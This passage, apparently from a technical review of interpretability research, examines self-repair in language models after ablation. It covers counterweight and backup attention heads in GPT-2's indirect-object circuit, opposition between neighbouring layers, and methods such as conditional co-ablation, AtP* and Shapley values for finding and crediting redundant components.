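The first term, the own term, is what the direction contributes from sources other than the core. In Qwen, neuron 13033 in layer 27 had an own term of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16, so it took about 2.95 points off the margin in the intact model, 1.79 at the midpoint and 0.63 after a full swap. A researcher who compared only the intact model with the full swap would record a gain of 2.3 points and might call it repair, although the neuron lowered the margin for the right verdict in all three cases.

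Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights, and the 16 with positive slopes, which pass on the core's signal, relays. They use "counterweight" broadly enough to include a direction in Mistral that adds 0.22 points to the right verdict in the intact model and 0.39 after a full swap, which is closer to a partial backup than to N in the toy network. The ratio of 52 to 16 applies only to directions chosen for their connection to words about truth.

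#### How straight is the line?

The figure of 68 comes from a test of whether the dose matters, which a curved response could also pass. To test whether the response was linear, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variation in these new measurements, depending on the model.

However, a curve through the same three points gave about one sixth of the line's squared error, and joining neighbouring measurements gave about one quarter. The response is therefore smooth and close to straight, but measurably curved. It levels off past a dose of −1, so the researchers couldn't test the line by extending it.

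These results are evidence against a component like B that stays at zero until the core's signal is gone and then switches on, but they don't rule out such components elsewhere in the network. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component with almost no connection to the core in the intact model could still activate only under ablation.

#### Predicting the response from the weights

If compensation is passive, the connections that produce it should already be present in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector that the core writes matches the vectors that each later direction reads. This alignment predicted how the directions ranked by slope size, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. It didn't predict the slopes' signs, so it could be used to estimate roughly how strongly a direction would respond, but not whether it would compensate or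 make the loss worse. Alignment also predicted the directions' contributions in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slopes.

The models responded the same way before instruction tuning, so the tuning didn't create the compensation. But a connection visible in the weights is compatible with both views, because a mechanism that training selected for repair would also have to be in the weights.

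#### The test on Mary and John

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core, and pairs of sentences in which the two names are swapped. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the change can affect them. Seven of these followed the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest in magnitude.

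Two of the remaining three heads, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded. Both are backup heads that resemble name movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that most of these look-alikes gained little. The third, negative head 11.10, had a curved response. It receives much of the core's signal through 10.7, and when the researchers moved 10.7 together with the core, the response became nearly straight. When they measured the intact contributions another way, all ten heads had reliable negative slopes, but the lines predicted new doses less well.

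The experiment also suggests why compensation varies so much between inputs. Replacing head 9.6's output with its average changes that output by a different amount on each pair of sentences, and for 40% of pairs the average was outside the range between the two natural values. Compensation will therefore look erratic even if the network responds to a given change in a fixed way. It is untested whether this explains the large differences between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found, since Ahmad and colleagues studied only verdicts at one answer position and this one circuit.

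### A corrector can also respond in a straight line

A straight line doesn't exclude error correction. Engineers often use proportional controllers, which apply a correction in proportion to the error. Suppose we add a component P to the toy network that works in this way. It estimates from other evidence that A should write 3, and writes one third of the shortfall:

P = (3 − A)/3

| A writes | N writes | P writes | B writes |
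|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 (intact) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

N and P have the same slope, and each restores 1 point when A is gone. They differ only by a constant on this sentence, so measuring the slope can't distinguish a passive counterweight from a corrector. The constant gives some information, because P contributes nothing when A is working normally, whereas Qwen's neuron 13033 strongly opposes the right verdict in the intact model.

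Not every direction in the dose study looks like N. The fitted line for neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral is 0.095 − 0.093*λ*, which means the neuron contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.19 points after a full swap, as P would. But because the equation includes an own term, the same line could also come from a neuron that independently supports the right verdict by 0.095 points and opposes the core.

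A component that corrects errors might also be active in the intact model, if earlier components regularly make them. If head 10.7 developed during training because it corrects crude copying, it is a learned corrector, but its response to a researcher's ablation is still a side effect.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Something like this routine correction also appears when an intact model processes ordinary text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. Across about 100,000 tokens, the two vectors tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the vectors have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.

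The researchers found the opposition in five of seven model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. It was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5% of training, but it was visible after 21% and then grew stronger. The opposition is therefore learned, and since it appears during pretraining, it doesn't depend on later fine-tuning.

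Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer responds to the first by multiplying the first layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 before the second layer received it. The second layer's opposition to that output grew almost in proportion to the factor. When they removed the output entirely, the second layer in some cases wrote in the same direction as the missing output.

This last result involves more than the removal of opposition. Once A was gone, N would write nothing, while P would supply part of what was missing. But two neighbouring layers might also write similar vectors because they read similar streams, and their opposition might normally hide the similarity. The researchers warn that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the effect may come from an unrelated kind of self-repair.

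The opposition is also selective. They calculated how the second layer responds to a small change along each direction in the stream. A response of −1 cancels the change completely, and a response of 0 leaves it alone. Along the 50 directions where the first layer had written most, the responses clustered around −1 and +0.5, so the second layer cancelled some parts of the output and strengthened others. In pairs of layers without the opposition, the responses clustered around 0.

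#### Rejecting wrong candidates

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer proposes several possible interpretations and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might use the surrounding text to remove the wrong ones. They did not test this proposal, but it is consistent with the observations that opposition was more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context, and that it increased with the length of the preceding text.

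If the proposal is right, networks do learn to correct errors, but the errors are provisional guesses made by an intact network. A layer that cancels wrong guesses will write something different when an ablation removes them, as N does. Cancellation can also serve other purposes, such as freeing space in the stream, but the researchers point out that this wouldn't explain why the next layer does the cancelling, since any later layer could.

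Opposition between neighbouring layers can't be the general cause of self-repair, because the pattern was absent in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues found backup heads. A single opposing head can also contribute too little to its layer's total output to be visible there, which is presumably why head 10.7 doesn't produce the pattern in GPT-2.

### Recovering from damaged text

Language models also recover from errors in their input, and in this case researchers can control whether training rewards recovery. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then deleted or replaced some numbers in new sequences and checked whether the models still continued them correctly.

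The larger, 10-layer model was still right half the time when 40% of the numbers were damaged. Since it had never trained on damaged sequences, training could not have directly rewarded recovery from such damage. A long sequence repeats its rule many times, so a model that combines evidence from many positions can tolerate losing some of them.

Garg and Beck then trained the model further on sequences with half of the numbers damaged. Afterwards, it reached 50% accuracy with 90% of the numbers damaged, and its accuracy on undamaged sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Robustness can therefore arise as a side effect and increase greatly once training rewards it. We can't tell just from seeing a network recover whether training rewarded the recovery or it arose as a side effect.

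The internal states look more like the model tolerating damage to the sequence than detecting and repairing it. When the model succeeded, its state at the final position stayed close to the state for the undamaged sequence in every layer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. Removing heads from one layer, even all eight, also made little difference on average. Recovery therefore probably didn't depend on a specialised head, though averaging over layers could hide one important layer.

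Garg and Beck describe recovery from damaged input as related to but distinct from self-repair after ablation. They also found recovery in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but web text contains misspellings and missing words, so those models' training probably included predicting text from damaged input.

### Small disturbances that fade

Some of the best evidence for learned correction comes from networks' resistance to small internal disturbances. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. At first the output hardly changed, then it changed abruptly. Researchers call the regions where the output hardly changes activation plateaus. These plateaus were absent in untrained models, and their edges became sharper with training and in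 larger models.

There is a theoretical reason to expect error correction. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for some property of the text. A network may represent more features than the stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, activity in one feature adds noise to others. To compute with such features over many layers, the network has to suppress this noise while preserving the features. It should therefore be more sensitive to a disturbance along one feature's direction than to one along a mixture of feature directions.

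Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They estimated features from matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and turned the stream in an early layer toward one feature, another feature, or a mixture of the two. They then measured how far they had to turn it before the stream near the end of the network changed by a set amount. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the sizes of the disturbance along the two features, their model of the response depends on

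*w*₁|*x*₁|ᵖ + *w*₂|*x*₂|ᵖ

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the network's sensitivities to each feature. With *p* = 2 and equal sensitivities, only the overall size of the disturbance matters. With a larger *p*, splitting a disturbance between two features weakens its effect. They measured a *p* of about 2.3 for these features and about 2 for random directions. The difference is modest: with equal sensitivities and *p* = 2.3, an even mixture has to be about 5% larger to have the same effect as a single feature.

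This supports the idea that networks learn to suppress noise between features. It is weaker evidence that they learn to repair missing components, because the theory requires the network to pass on changes along real features. Removing a name mover deletes part of the signal for "Mary", and a mechanism that preserved features and suppressed noise could not restore it. Saturation can also produce plateaus. For example, a head that gives nearly all its attention to one word will barely respond to a small change in its scores.

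Larger disturbances can also fade. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added vectors for unrelated concepts to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vectors' effect shrank over later layers, and the stream turned back toward its original direction. Dilution may explain part of this, because each later layer adds its usual output to the stream, so a fixed disturbance becomes a smaller share of the total.

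Models can also correct themselves in writing. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) disturbed Llama-3.3-70B's activations and measured how often the model explicitly corrected its answer. Setting 26 internal features to zero lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. This differs from self-repair within the computation of one token because the model can read the words it has already written.

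### Does each layer improve the last one's guess?

Under the iterative inference hypothesis, which Patrawala and colleagues discuss as background, a transformer refines its internal representation layer by layer. If so, self-repair would occur without any component that responds specifically to damage.

Suppose the stream starts 8 points short of the best value for a prediction, and each of three layers closes half of the remaining gap. The layers write 4, 2 and 1, leaving a gap of 1. If we remove the first layer, the other two write 4 and 2, leaving a gap of 2. The removed layer had contributed 4 points, but the output is only 1 point worse because the later layers restored 3 points by applying the same rule to a larger gap.

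In this example every layer is a corrector like P, and training rewarded the corrections because they improve ordinary predictions. The layers therefore do correct errors, as the correction view holds, but they do nothing special after an ablation, as the passive view holds. The example's three layers all write in the same direction, whereas neighbouring layers in many real models partly oppose each other. One possible explanation is that each layer overshoots the best value and the next moves the stream back.

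### What dropout can tell us

The view that self-repair is learned error correction is most plausible for models trained with dropout. GPT-2 was trained with dropout and has backup heads, as this view predicts, but the Hydra effect appeared in a model trained without dropout.

By contrast, opposition between neighbouring layers is absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues note that Phi-3, like GPT-2, has dropout after its attention and MLP layers, and they tentatively suggest that these architectures might explain the absence. Comparing published models can't settle this, because they also differ in size, training data and other aspects of design.

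The passive view therefore explains the most closely measured compensating components well, though training may have produced some of them for routine error correction. There is much less evidence that training selected any of them to replace a missing component.

### Experiments that would separate the views

Researchers could test whether a later component works like N or P by choosing one sentence on which a head normally contributes 3 points and another on which it contributes 6, then setting its contribution to 3 on both. A counterweight like N responds only to what the head writes, so it would write −1 both times. A corrector like P would write 0 on the first sentence and +1 on the second, where the head is 3 points short of its normal output. In a real model, researchers would need many sentences and would have to check that the later component wasn't responding to some other difference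 between them.

Graded doses could also reveal switches like B, but only if the researchers include components that look idle in the intact model. A sample chosen for words about truth, or from a published circuit, could easily miss them.

To test whether backup heads are useful in ordinary text, researchers could look for unaltered sentences on which the name movers attend to the wrong word, and check whether the backups contribute more there than on similar sentences where the name movers succeed. If they do, training could have rewarded the backups for repair. If the backups respond only to ablations, it is much less likely that training selected them for repair.

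The most decisive experiment would be to train several copies of a model on the same data, some normally, some with dropout and some with whole heads removed at random, and then compare how they compensate for the same ablation. Garg and Beck's result suggests that rewarding recovery would strengthen it. Researchers could use the normally trained copies to measure how much compensation arises without that reward. They could then compare the weights of all the copies to see whether the reward strengthens existing counterweights or produces components that respond only when something is missing.

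## How can backup components that look idle be found?

The surest way to find a backup is to remove the components it backs up and retest the remaining ones. Tests on the intact network can miss it completely. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's other heads by how much removing each one alone changed the output, and none of the eight backup name movers were in the top 20.

Removing components in every combination isn't practical, since GPT-2 small has almost half a million groups of three heads. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that need less compute but can still detect a backup.

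### Noising and denoising

Activation patching can run in two directions. Both need a clean input, such as the Mary-and-John sentence, and a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names.

- **Noising** runs the network on the clean input and gives one component its output from the corrupted input.
- **Denoising** runs the network on the corrupted input and gives one component its output from the clean input.

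In terms of Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gates, noising finds both components of an AND gate but neither of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

Denoising fails to detect B, even though it seems to be the right test for backups, which behave roughly like OR gates. Suppose every component in the toy network writes 0 on the corrupted input. B also writes 0 on the clean input, because A is working, so denoising B replaces a 0 with a 0.

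Another kind of dormant backup always writes its signal, but a later component doesn't use that signal while A is working. Denoising can find this kind because the backup has an output to copy.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third gate, the ADDER, in which contributions sum, as those of A and D do. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then compare the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates.

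The gates also explain why standard searches leave out backups. Most searches use noising and look for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output. Such a circuit needs every connection of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one from each OR gate. The search can drop the other OR connections and still reproduce the output, and repeated runs may drop different ones.

Chen, Yang and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it destroys the behaviour, a different test from the one Wang and colleagues used. The smallest circuit that passes this test includes every connection of the OR and ADDER gates, but only one from each AND gate. They report that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths with different functions that are all necessary.

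The comparison works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the noising search keeps more connections, some ADDER connections will appear only in its results, and the method will mislabel them as AND. Gates are also all-or-nothing, whereas the backups in GPT-2 small restore only part of what is lost. Finally, the combined method, like denoising alone, cannot detect a backup that writes nothing in the intact network.

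### Removing two components

The interaction between two components is also how much more removing one lowers the score when the other is already gone. Removing B from the toy network lowers the score by 0 points with A present and by 1 point without it, so the interaction is again 1. Removing F lowers the score by 2 points with E present and by 0 without it, so the interaction of this jointly necessary pair is −2.

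Vaidyanathan and colleagues used this measure to find a backup that an earlier study of GPT-2 small had not reported. The prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should prefer endings above 32. The earlier study described the first few MLP layers as a chain in which most rely on the ones before them. Removing MLP 1 alone lowered the model's preference for valid endings by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each layer partly makes up for the loss of the other.

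However, a positive interaction doesn't prove that a component is a backup. Removing N raises the toy network's margin by 1 with A present and changes nothing without it, so N's interaction with A is also 0 − (−1) = 1. Negative head 10.7 and S-inhibition head 8.6 in GPT-2 small also have a positive interaction. Replacing 10.7's output raises the margin by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 without 8.6. To distinguish a backup from a counterweight, researchers have to look at both losses as well as the difference between them.

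### The interaction inside an ordinary patching score

Even a score for a single component contains an interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show this with two quantities from the statistics of cause and effect. If *Y* is the margin, then:

natural indirect effect = *Y*(clean) − *Y*(clean, with the component's corrupted output)

pure indirect effect = *Y*(corrupted, with the component's clean output) − *Y*(corrupted)

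natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

Noising measures a component's natural effect, and denoising measures its pure effect. The interaction is the part of the effect that depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the clean or the corrupted input.

In the toy network, A's natural effect is 4 − 3 = 1. To find its pure effect, we insert A's 3 points into a corrupted run where everything else writes 0. N responds with −1 and B has no name to copy, so the margin rises to 2. The interaction is 1 − 2 = −1, and its size matches the one point that B restores in the clean run. N's response is the same in both runs, so it cancels. Redundancy makes this interaction negative but the interaction between two removals positive, because the two formulas are defined with opposite signs.

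The researchers measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences, with three unrelated names in each corrupted sentence. These are six of the heads:

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Natural effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | +0.481 | +0.113 | −0.368 |
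| 5.5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest natural effect. Head 9.6 ranks second by pure effect and 142nd by natural effect, which makes it look as if it worked against "Mary". The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by natural effect.

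Ranking by the pure effect misses most of the heads that detect repetition. A corrupted sentence has no repeated name, so when a researcher restores one of these heads alone, there is no repetition for it to detect. Of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by pure effect. All nine are in the top 26 by natural effect, but that ranking doesn't recover the whole circuit either.

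Scores for single heads also don't predict what happens when many heads are missing. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Once the circuit is gone, the heads outside it push toward the wrong name, so replacing their outputs too makes the loss smaller. The pattern held for 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

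#### When the interaction is small

The researchers also derived a formula for the size of the interaction:

interaction = *δ*ₘᵀ *H* *δ*ᵣ

Here *δ*ₘ is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, *δ*ᵣ is the corresponding difference in everything that reaches the next layer without passing through the component, and *H* is the average matrix of second derivatives of the later computation. The interaction is zero if later layers just add the two changes, and it is usually small if the clean and corrupted inputs are similar.

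Swapping only the two names gave a rank correlation of 0.919 between natural and pure effects in GPT-2 small. With three unrelated names the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. But the name swap leaves all four induction heads outside the top 26 by natural effect, so choosing similar inputs isn't a solution.

The formula also raises doubts about a common benchmark for circuit-finding methods, which uses small transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of the 129 programs tested, every interaction was practically zero. A method can therefore do well on the benchmark without being able to handle the interactions in a trained model.

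### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues start from a set *S* of main components that the researcher already knows, such as the three name movers. Their method, conditional co-ablation, removes each remaining component *u* twice, once from the intact model and once after *S* is gone. It then measures how much larger the second effect is:

score(*u*) = 𝓔(*z*ₛ − *z*ₛ₊ᵤ) − 𝓔(*z* − *z*ᵤ)

In this formula, *z* is the intact model's list of logits, and the subscripts show what the researchers removed. The function 𝓔 measures the size of a change *v* in the logits:

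𝓔(*v*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)², averaged over inputs

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token *i*, and *v̄* is the average of *v* weighted by those probabilities. A change that raises every logit by the same amount scores 0, and changes to very unlikely tokens hardly affect the score.

For the toy network, we can use the squared change in the margin as 𝓔 and let *S* contain only A. U is the idle component that always writes 0.

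| Component | Loss with A present | Loss with A gone | Interaction with A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1² − 0² = 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2² − 2² = 0 |
| U | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0² − (−1)² = −1 |

The score ranks B first and N last, although both have the same interaction with A. It also distinguishes B from U, which removing any single component from the intact network cannot do. When *S* contains several components, the score reflects a candidate's interactions with every combination of them, without requiring a separate measurement for each combination. Scoring the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small took 283 evaluations in addition to the intact run.

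#### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

To prove that scores from the intact model can fail, Gong and colleagues constructed this case:

logits = base + [*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*] *w*

The variable *q* is 1 when the main components are present and 0 when they are absent. The backup's output *b* is 1, and *w* is the change in the logits that produces the right answer. An irrelevant component also outputs 1, but nothing in the network uses that output.

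When *q* = 1, the bracket equals 1 for any *b*, so removing the backup changes nothing and the derivative with respect to *b* is 0. The irrelevant component has the same activation, derivative and removal effect. When *q* = 0, the bracket equals *b*, so removing the backup loses the whole answer, while removing the irrelevant component still changes nothing.

The proof covers only scores calculated from a component's own activation, derivative and single-removal effect in the intact model. It doesn't cover comparisons between components. It also doesn't cover denoising, which could detect this backup because the backup's output is 1 throughout.

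#### How well it finds the known backups

The researchers tested each score by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Effect of removing it after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
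| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity, intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention from the last word to "Mary", intact model | 0.96 |

The difference between the first three rows shows why the subtraction matters: some heads have a large effect whether or not the name movers are present, and a score taken only after the removal does not separate them from the backups. The researchers also removed 16 other groups of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in how much they disturbed the output. The average AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method's result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the removal disturbs the output.

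The comparison proves less because the two simple measurements in the last two rows, both made on the intact model, do about as well as conditional co-ablation. These eight heads therefore aren't hidden in the way the proof's backup is. However, the first measurement requires knowing which heads are the name movers, and the second requires knowing what they do.

Even with an AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight top-ranked heads are documented backups. Some of the other four may be real backups that Wang and colleagues' cut-off excluded. Wang and colleagues identified the documented backups by removing the name movers, so Gong and colleagues checked whether their result depended on that labelling method. They built a second reference set from heads that resemble name movers but contribute little in the intact model, without using measurements taken after a removal. The set contained five heads,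 two of which were not on the original list. After the name movers were removed, these five contributed more than matched control heads. Conditional co-ablation found them with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing heads from the intact model.

#### Freezing the selected heads

The researchers also ran their freezing test on the heads that the method selected. With the name movers gone, freezing the eight highest-scoring heads lowered the margin by a further 0.90 points, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads.

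But freezing the eight heads most correlated with the name movers lowered the margin by 1.97, and freezing eight heads that included no documented backups lowered it by 1.36. A large drop therefore shows that the frozen heads matter after the removal, but not that they are backups. Freezing a counterweight such as head 10.7 also lowers the margin, because it keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength.

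The researchers then compared two ablations, one removing the name movers and the eight heads they had selected, the other removing the name movers and the eight documented backups. The margins differed by 0.99 points on average. With eight random heads in place of the selected ones, the difference was 1.24, so the method was only modestly better than chance on this measure. Its advantage was clearer in the output probabilities, where the divergence was 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random heads.

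#### Other tasks and models

Evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests in GPT-2 small, which covered four kinds of main component, the score correlated positively with how much repair each head provided. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the score only weakly predicts how heads rank by the repair they provide.

Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each one, they removed four induction heads together with the ten heads that scored highest, and measured the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. The damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when they chose the ten heads at random.

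This doesn't show that the ten heads were backups, because any selection of important heads would do more damage than a random one. A derivative-based score from the intact models did slightly better on average (6.86 times the random damage, compared with 6.70). The method also requires a known set of main components, and finding that set is a separate problem.

### Two studies of the same eight heads

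The two 2026 measurements of the Mary-and-John backups seem to conflict. Gong and colleagues found that the eight heads' combined contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68, when the name movers were removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four heads that most resemble name movers hardly changed.

The conflict mostly disappears if we add up the second study's results for all eight heads. The table gives each head's effect on the margin, measured by noising, before and after the name movers were removed. Asterisks mark the four look-alikes.

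| Head | Name movers present | Name movers gone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |
| 10.2 | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
| 10.6 \* | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
| 11.9 | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |
| 10.1 \* | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 \* | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.10 \* | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |
| Sum | +0.450 | +1.508 | +1.058 |

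The sum also roughly triples, and its increase of 1.06 is close to the 1.11 that Gong and colleagues found. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for about 80% of the increase, and the four look-alikes for about 10%. The group therefore compensates mostly through heads that don't closely resemble name movers.

The close match between the totals is partly luck, because the studies measured different things. Gong and colleagues set the name movers' outputs to zero and added up the backups' direct contributions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from three-name sentences and measured total effects, which include the responses of later components. Adding up the eight heads' individual total effects also ignores interactions among them.

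The choice of replacement probably doesn't explain why the studies differ. Conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.941 when it replaced a component's output with zeros, 0.974 with averages, and 0.961 with outputs from other inputs.

The label "backup" causes part of the confusion. Wang and colleagues chose these heads by their effect after the removal, without requiring that the effect had grown. Head 10.10 contributes about the same amount with or without the removal, so it is better described as a minor name mover. Something other than duplication of the name movers must reduce its effect in the intact model, although its negative interaction in the single-head test might suggest duplication. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not identify the cause.

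Head 11.2 also shows a weakness of conditional co-ablation. The score compares the sizes of two effects and ignores their direction, so a head whose effect on the margin changed from −1 to +1 would score 0. Based on the figures in the table, head 11.2 would score below 0 if 𝓔 measured only the margin. The real score covers the whole output distribution, so it may still rank 11.2 higher.

### Correcting derivative-based scores

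Removing components one at a time is slow in a large model. Attribution patching (AtP), which Kramár and colleagues studied, estimates all their effects at once by multiplying each component's change in output by the derivative of the final result with respect to that output. It can miss components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if a component adds 3 points and a later layer removes 3 in response, the derivative is 0 and the component looks irrelevant.

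Their corrected method, AtP*, deals with this by blocking the derivative through one layer at a time. With *L* layers, the score is

(1/(*L* − 1)) Σₗ |estimate with layer *l* blocked|

In the example, blocking the layer that cancels the contribution gives an estimate of 3, and blocking any other layer gives 0. In a 12-layer model the score is 3/11, or about 0.27, so the method now detects the component. AtP* has a second correction for cases where attention is almost entirely on one position. In these cases, a small change in an attention score has little effect, even if a large change would matter.

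These corrections help find a component like A, whose effect other components hide. They are much less useful for finding a backup, which has little effect until A is gone. AtP* (without the attention correction, which doesn't apply to whole heads) had an AUC of 0.665 on the eight backup heads and ranked none of them in its top eight.

Gong and colleagues then ranked heads by how much their AtP* scores changed when the name movers were removed. The AUC rose to 0.938, almost the same as for conditional co-ablation. Comparing the two states evidently matters more than whether researchers use derivatives or removals. Gong and colleagues also cite Ye's *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) among studies that find redundancy by removing components together.

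### A search that found no backup

Some searches find no backup. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied what leads models to continue a sentence with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm". They measured the average logit of over 400 words for people minus that of a similar number of words for things.

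In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, ranking connections between components by a derivative-based score revealed circuits that recovered at least 85% of the preference. Cutting only the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered the recovered share to below 6% in every model. Cutting other groups of 20 high-ranking connections never lowered it below 58%.

Punzo and colleagues looked for backups by deleting the whole circuit and searching the remaining connections for another one. The best new circuit in any model recovered less than 0.05% of the preference. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best new circuit recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%.

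This is good evidence against a compact second circuit that works independently of the first. But the researchers caution that a backup could be spread over many connections, or might appear only with different data or a different measure. The deletions also probably removed information that any backup would need. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer had one of the highest scores, and a late backup can't restore the preference if information about the verb never reaches it. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by removing only the last heads in the chain. A similar test on animacy would remove only the late MLP layers that contribute most directly to the preference.

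## How should credit be divided among redundant components?

Researchers often divide credit using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. In a network, they start with the components ablated and restore them one at a time. A component's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output when restored, taken over all possible orders.

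If D and N stay in place in the toy network, only A and B share the credit. The margin is 4 with both, 4 with only A, 3 with only B and 2 with neither, so the credit to divide is 4 − 2 = 2 points.

| Order of restoration | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Removing each component alone from the intact network gives A 1 point and B 0, because the method measures only what a component adds when all the others are already present. It leaves the other point uncredited, whereas Shapley values always sum to the full amount.

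The difference between Shapley values and single removal is largest for a pure OR gate. Suppose either of two components is enough to supply 2 points. Whichever is added first contributes 2 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 1, or half the total. Single removal gives each a value of zero, because the remaining component still supplies the 2 points.

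### The formula and its conditions

Let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the components in *S* are intact, and let *n* be the number of components. The Shapley value of component *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*))

The sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

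This is the only way to divide the total that meets three conditions:

- **Symmetry:** two components that add the same amount to every set receive equal credit.
- **Dummy:** a component that adds nothing to any set receives no credit.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two other scores, a component's credit is the sum of its credits under each.

The dummy condition gives the idle component U a value of 0, while B receives 0.5. Additivity means a component's credit for the average margin over many sentences equals the average of its credits for individual sentences.

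Biologists used the same approach to analyze experiments that damage several parts of an organism at once, as in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applies it to every neuron and connection in an artificial network.

### Telling backups from partners

Shapley values can't distinguish components that replace each other from components that need each other. Components E and F add 2 points when both are present and nothing when only one is. Whichever is added second contributes 2 points, so averaging over the two orders gives each a value of 1, the same as each component of the OR gate.

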